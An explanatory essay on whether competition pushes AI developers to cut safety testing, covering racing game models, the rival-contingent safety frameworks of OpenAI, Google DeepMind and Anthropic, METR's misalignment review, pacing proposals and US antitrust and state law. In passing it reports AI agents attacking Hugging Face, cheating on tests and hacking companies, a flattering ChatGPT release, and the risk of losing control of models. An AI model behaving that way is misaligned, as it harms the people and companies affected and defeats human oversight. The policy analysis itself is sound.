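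For chatbots, this suggests that competition will improve some kinds of safety much more than others. A programmer soon notices if a model deletes the wrong file, and can quickly try a rival's tool. But a customer cannot easily tell whether the model would help a stranger make a biological weapon, and may prefer a version with fewer restrictions because it refuses fewer harmless requests. Large companies and governments can demand test results before they buy, but they too are likely to care most about harm to themselves.

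Askell and colleagues also question how much companies gain by being first. A company that enters a market later can learn from the leader's research, knows more about what customers want and faces less uncertainty about regulation. Some studies have found that these advantages often outweigh those of moving first. If that is true of AI, companies have less reason to cut testing to launch earlier.

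The history of chatbots gives this some support, since Google later caught up with OpenAI on benchmarks and Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue. Still, ChatGPT has kept the largest audience, so moving first probably helped OpenAI with consumers.

Most of this reasoning assumes that companies care only about profit. Askell and colleagues don't believe this, but they use the assumption to study something close to the worst case. They also warn that the assumption can be self-fulfilling, because a company that expects its rivals to put profit first has more reason to do the same.

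### How well do chatbots fit the models?

The chatbot business has had more than one winner so far. OpenAI and Anthropic lead in different markets, and many customers use more than one product. A developer that launches a month late may lose some sales, but it can still win customers with its next model. In the game's terms, the gain from cutting tests is probably much less than 30 for most launches.

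Companies also play this game repeatedly, which gives them a reason not to cut their tests. With *c* at 20, suppose each company tests fully as long as the other does, and both cut their tests permanently after either one cheats. A company that cheats gains 10 once, by getting 60 instead of 50, and then loses 40 in every later round. Cheating is worthwhile only if the company values each round at less than 20% of the one before.

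When accidents are less damaging, restraint is harder to sustain. With *c* at 5, a company has to value each round at more than about 71% of the previous one to keep testing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also finds that companies race when the risk is low. These results suggest that developers may find it easier to keep testing for hacking or biological weapons risks than for flattery, which seems less serious at each launch.

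This kind of restraint works only if each company can tell when another cuts its tests, and often they can't. The public learned of OpenAI's shorter testing in 2024 and 2025 mainly from unnamed staff. If a company needs one extra round to discover that its rival has cheated, the 20% in the first example rises to about 45%. Companies can match a rival's speed much more easily than its care in testing, because launches are public and most of the testing before them isn't.

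Ordinary chatbot failures are easier to see. Users noticed the flattering version of ChatGPT within days, and OpenAI withdrew it. Such a failure mainly hurts the company responsible and may send its customers to rivals, whereas the accidents in the game hurt both companies equally. Competition therefore protects against ordinary failures much more than against a catastrophe that would ruin every company at once, since no rival would be left to benefit.

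The single-winner models may describe the future market better than the current one. Anthropic's business plan relies on AI that speeds up its own AI research. If that works well enough, a small lead could grow until nobody else could catch up. In 2019, Askell and colleagues considered the case for such an outcome speculative, and it remains uncertain. But company leaders who believe that one developer will soon gain a permanent lead have a reason to cut safety tests now, even if they turn out to be wrong.

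## Can companies keep safety promises while rivals press ahead?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all have safety frameworks that take into account what their rivals do. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards. Google DeepMind may delay some protections until others adopt them. For more than two years, Anthropic promised to stop training a model if it couldn't put the right safeguards in place, but since February 2026 its promises to delay have depended mostly on what its competitors do. In autumn 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both proposed ways for companies to slow down together.

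### When a rival is less careful

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI has to confirm rigorously that the risks have really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

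These conditions bar OpenAI from using the clause in secret or merely because a rival is faster, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to humanity's survival. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis, argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment in any case, because it leaves open how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

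Google DeepMind had taken a similar position two months earlier, in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It argued that some protections do society much less good if only one company adopts them. It presented these protections as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption might depend on whether other companies adopted them too.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) also had an exception, in a footnote. It allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk. It promised that if it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge how dangerous AI had become, including its own models, and press the US government to act.

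### Anthropic's promise to pause

The main text of that policy was much stricter than the footnote. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, each for more dangerous models than the last. If a model needed level 3 and the company couldn't provide it immediately, Anthropic had to find an equally protective temporary measure. Failing that, it would withdraw the model from customers or, if the problem was the risk of theft, delete it. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough. Anthropic expected to need the harshest steps only rarely.

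On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the general promise to pause. An Anthropic executive told *TIME* that it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change, only one of which is about acting alone.

Safety tests rarely gave a clear answer. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but it couldn't persuade them without clear evidence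 that a model had crossed one.

Anthropic also blamed the political climate, in which governments had come to care more about competitiveness than safety. It thought the higher safety levels might be impossible for one company to reach alone. According to a RAND report it cited, the top level of security against theft is "currently not possible" and will likely require help from the national security community.

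The last reason can also count against Anthropic. If no company can protect a very dangerous model from the best-equipped thieves, a promise to pause until it can do so would stop Anthropic for a long time. Anthropic took this as a sign that the promise was unrealistic. A critic could reply that the promise was meant to stop a company in that position.

### What replaced it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company's commitments include keeping its level 3 protections, publishing safety goals and grading its own progress, and reporting regularly on the risks of its models. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations unilaterally.

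An appendix covers three situations in which competitors' behaviour affects Anthropic's duties. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models. Anthropic's test is roughly whether its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or whether AI has doubled the pace of progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
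| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their precautions, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

None of these covers the most likely kind of race, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic does not promise to delay in such a race. It does say it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, and in April it revised the policy partly to make that clearer.

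The rewrite also reversed the default when Anthropic doesn't know what rivals are doing. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to pause unless it could identify a reckless competitor. Under the new one, it has to delay only if it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor is careful, or that none is close. Companies reveal little about their tests and safeguards, so such evidence will often be missing. Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't have enough information and will have to use its judgement.

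### An honest condition or an escape clause?

Anthropic argues that pausing alone wouldn't stop the race. If it paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. It concedes that this hasn't happened yet. On this view, the company would probably have broken its old promise under pressure, and it is better to admit that beforehand. A conditional promise can also give rivals a reason to be careful, which an unconditional one can't, because Anthropic has to be careful if they are.

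Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken a promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes a widespread view that companies' safety commitments are now worth very little, and that Anthropic will make some effort but nothing that would much interfere with its business. A company doesn't need a promise to make it careful when being careful barely affects its business. The old promise to pause would have mattered only when pausing would do serious harm to the business, and that harm is greatest when rivals are close behind.

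Anthropic's own account partly supports the critics. The company says its old policy worked internally because staff had to treat safeguards as requirements for launching a model, which led them to develop much better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. If an unconditional promise achieved all that, weakening it does some harm even if the company never had to pause. Anthropic hopes its published goals will put similar pressure on staff, but missing a goal doesn't delay a launch.

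The argument about rivals is also stronger for some dangers than for others. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one unguarded model. If a rival already offers one that is just as capable, a second adds fairly little risk. But each company separately risks losing control of its own model. If two companies each run a 2% risk of this, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses control is almost 4%. The second company nearly doubles the danger, and the first company's risk doesn't excuse that. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should therefore make its clause much harder to use for loss of control than for misuse, if OpenAI applies the condition strictly.

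The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI paused part of its training that summer while it trailed Anthropic, as its framework required, though it had just had a serious accident. Anthropic then postponed training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and the model's alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident had forced the delay and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "very substantial" in a race in which American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's delay shows that a company can be more careful than its policy requires, but outsiders can't hold it to a delay it never promised, and it was ahead at the time.

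### Who checks?

Anthropic has promised to hire an outside reviewer about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures. The review doesn't cover whether the results were safe. Anthropic also has to submit some of its risk reports to outside experts, with few or no passages removed.

METR published one such review in October 2026, *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

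METR's review assessed the level of risk, so it doesn't establish whether Anthropic kept or broke a promise. The review is still worrying for anyone relying on those promises, because the main reason for reassurance was that the models weren't capable enough yet, and competition makes models more capable every few months.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". By the next day more than 1,200 people had signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary, but did not ask for a slowdown yet.

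Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) takes its title from the standard name for the kind of game in which both companies cut their tests. Conditional promises are useful only if companies can check on each other. With tools for verifying what a rival is training, a company that slowed down could find out sooner if its rival hadn't.

OpenAI endorsed the effort as a company. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it said it expected that "at some point in the future" the world would need to pace the advance of AI. That commits OpenAI to very little, but a company that planned to race whatever happened would have had no reason to support tools for stopping the race.

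### Amodei's waiting period

In September, Amodei went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. On 30 November he outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still opposes a pause because he thinks that authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely.

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the CEO's plan. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine every frontier model, and the government could block releases and internal training. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. The fourth principle is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement,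 in which AI improves itself without people, and the fifth is an industry-wide limit on how fast AI advances.

Amodei's proposed speed limit on AI could be a waiting period during which a company couldn't use a much stronger new model to help build the next one. He proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has voluntarily adopted one of 14 days, Parekh (2026) notes in a newsletter. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's wait could grow over time.

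The difference between a 14-day wait and a 90-day wait is larger than it looks. Suppose a company finishes a major model every 120 days, and each new model doubles the speed of its research. While the company waits to use a new model, its research continues at the old speed.

| Waiting period | Research done in 120 days, counted in days at the old speed | Research lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | |
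| 14 days | 226 | 6% |
| 60 days | 180 | 25% |
| 90 days | 150 | 38% |

A company might well accept a 6% loss on its own. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, which suggests investors didn't mind, though a single morning's price is weak evidence. A company that waited 90 days alone would do 150 days' worth of research while its rival did 240, and it would fall further behind with every model. If the law made both wait, both would do 150 and neither would gain on the other. The wait would also make a small lead less valuable, because the leader couldn't immediately use its better model to extend that lead.

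Such a law would be hard to write. It would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could avoid it by finishing a series of slightly better models, each just below that threshold. Someone would also have to monitor the company's internal use of its models, which customers and rivals can't see. That is probably why the plan includes embedded evaluators, since without a way to check compliance, the waiting period would slow only the companies that obeyed it.

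Amodei wants a law because "no one should trust self-regulation" as a complete solution, and because a single company breaking its promises could put the public at risk. An American law wouldn't bind developers in China, so he also wants to keep restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, block its remote use of data centres, and stop its companies from copying American models. The combination would work only if the restrictions slowed Chinese developers at least as much as the law slowed American ones.

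### The charge of regulatory capture

Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reports that people outside Anthropic received the plan coolly. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". Regulatory capture is when an industry gets rules that serve its own interests, for example by keeping out new competitors.

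Parts of the plan could favor Anthropic over its competitors. Compulsory testing costs a small company a much larger share of its income than it costs Anthropic, though Anthropic does recommend sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens. A limit on how fast the industry advances could also preserve Anthropic's lead. The waiting period favors Anthropic less clearly, because the company with the best model gives up the most while it waits. A competitor whose new model isn't much stronger than its last one could keep working and catch up.

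In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is also suspicious of Amodei's position but draws the opposite conclusion from Sacks. He agrees that commercial incentives are driving a race to the bottom and that regulation can change those incentives, but he objects to letting an industry police itself on the advice of the company that is winning. Even if both critics are right about Anthropic's interests, that does not settle whether a waiting period would make AI safer.

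Sacks's opposition affects whether the plan can become law. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto anything they passed, and he doubted that enough Republicans would help override a veto.

### OpenAI's capability limits

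OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. As Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, companies would agree on a limit and would have to put safeguards in place before going beyond it and moving on to the next one.

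If companies had to stop at a limit until their safeguards were adequate, reaching it a month before a rival would be worth much less. The leader's best way to pull ahead again would be to finish its safety work first, so competition would favour good safeguards. But the same incentive would tempt the company to declare its safeguards adequate too early, so the result would depend on who made that decision.

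The companies would also need a measure of capability. A week earlier OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested one in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text before any further training. The developer gives the model a passage, has it predict each token from the ones before, and records the probability *p* that it gave to the token that really came next. Over *N* tokens,

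loss = −(log₂ *p*₁ + log₂ *p*₂ + … + log₂ *p*_N) / *N*

perplexity = 2^loss

If a model gives every correct token a probability of one in eight, its loss is 3 and its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity.

Companies would have to calculate it in the same way. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250. If the first has a loss of 3 bits per token, its total loss on the passage is 3,000 bits. The second has the same total loss over more tokens, so its loss per token is 2.4 bits and its perplexity is about 5.3 instead of 8. Measuring the loss per letter of text would avoid this problem.

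Pachocki published OpenAI's figures even though they show competitors where the company stands, because he thought shared safety measures were more urgent. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures in reply. Rivals rarely share such information, and neither company was guaranteed anything in return.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan raises three objections to using perplexity as a limit. The measure misses much of what makes a model capable, because it doesn't account for what the model later learns through reinforcement learning. A limit would therefore push companies to do more reinforcement learning. Two developers could also stop at the same perplexity, and one could then train its model to be far better at hacking without crossing the limit.

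Kaplan also objects that companies could easily game the measure. A company close to a limit would want its model to look weak, so it might leave out training text that resembles the test passages. The model would then predict those passages badly but still be just as good at programming. Pachocki's plan allows for other measurements alongside perplexity, which would make this harder. Kaplan is willing to work on shared measures with other companies.

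### Would a joint slowdown be legal?

Competitors in the United States can't simply agree to slow down. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to release products later or make them less capable would limit what customers can buy. A good motive may not be a sufficient defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding because they thought cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because Congress had already chosen competition, and a profession couldn't overrule that choice.

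*Coordinated Pausing* proposes that developers pause together when tests reveal dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The paper treats competition law as one of the main obstacles. A company can pause alone without any legal risk, but asking its rivals to promise the same can raise legal problems.

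Some forms of cooperation carry much less antitrust risk than others. Companies may generally work together on how to test for a danger or report an accident, because this doesn't determine what they sell or when. They may also lobby together for a law, so the July statement and joint support for Amodei's plan raise few problems. If Congress imposed a waiting period, companies would need no agreement with each other to observe it. Congress could also exempt safety agreements from the Sherman Act.

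OpenAI's limits come closer to breaking competition law. Under Pachocki's plan, as Kaplan describes it, each company would adopt the common limits individually. Competition law allows a company to set its own policy and even to copy a rival's, but courts can infer an agreement from private talks followed by matching behaviour. Companies worried about this could discuss measures of capability openly and let a government set the limits.

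### What the law already requires

California, New York and the European Union have binding rules for frontier developers. The rules require a good deal of disclosure, and the EU also requires testing, but none of them sets a minimum number of days for testing.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about any serious incident within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Under both laws, a company could test a model for three days and comply, if its own framework didn't require more.

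The EU's AI Act goes further than California's law, which mainly checks a company against its own promises. Under the Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce any serious risks they find. A voluntary code of practice explains in more detail how to comply. A European regulator could therefore object to a very poor test.

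Companies can change those promises. California lets a developer weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could have dropped its promise to pause by following this process. A company that breaks its framework without changing it faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic was earning about every eight minutes in August 2026.

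Anthropic and OpenAI also keep their legal duties in separate documents from their voluntary policies. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* for California and the EU, while its Preparedness Framework remains its foundation for managing the most serious risks and includes practices that go beyond the law. This separation is a sensible way to deal with different legal definitions, but it probably makes the most ambitious promises harder to enforce, because a state can more easily act on a document the law requires than on one a company wrote by choice.

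The American laws may not cover every leading model. They define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's usual threshold. In December Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer. If he counted calculations as the law does, Anthropic could have released those models without the report that California requires, although it publishes system cards anyway.

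State lawmakers know that their rules leave gaps. In September the sponsors of three state laws called recent cases of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies "a warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). Amodei wants any federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas. California or New York could then set a minimum testing time, which any developer selling there would have to meet whatever its rivals did elsewhere.
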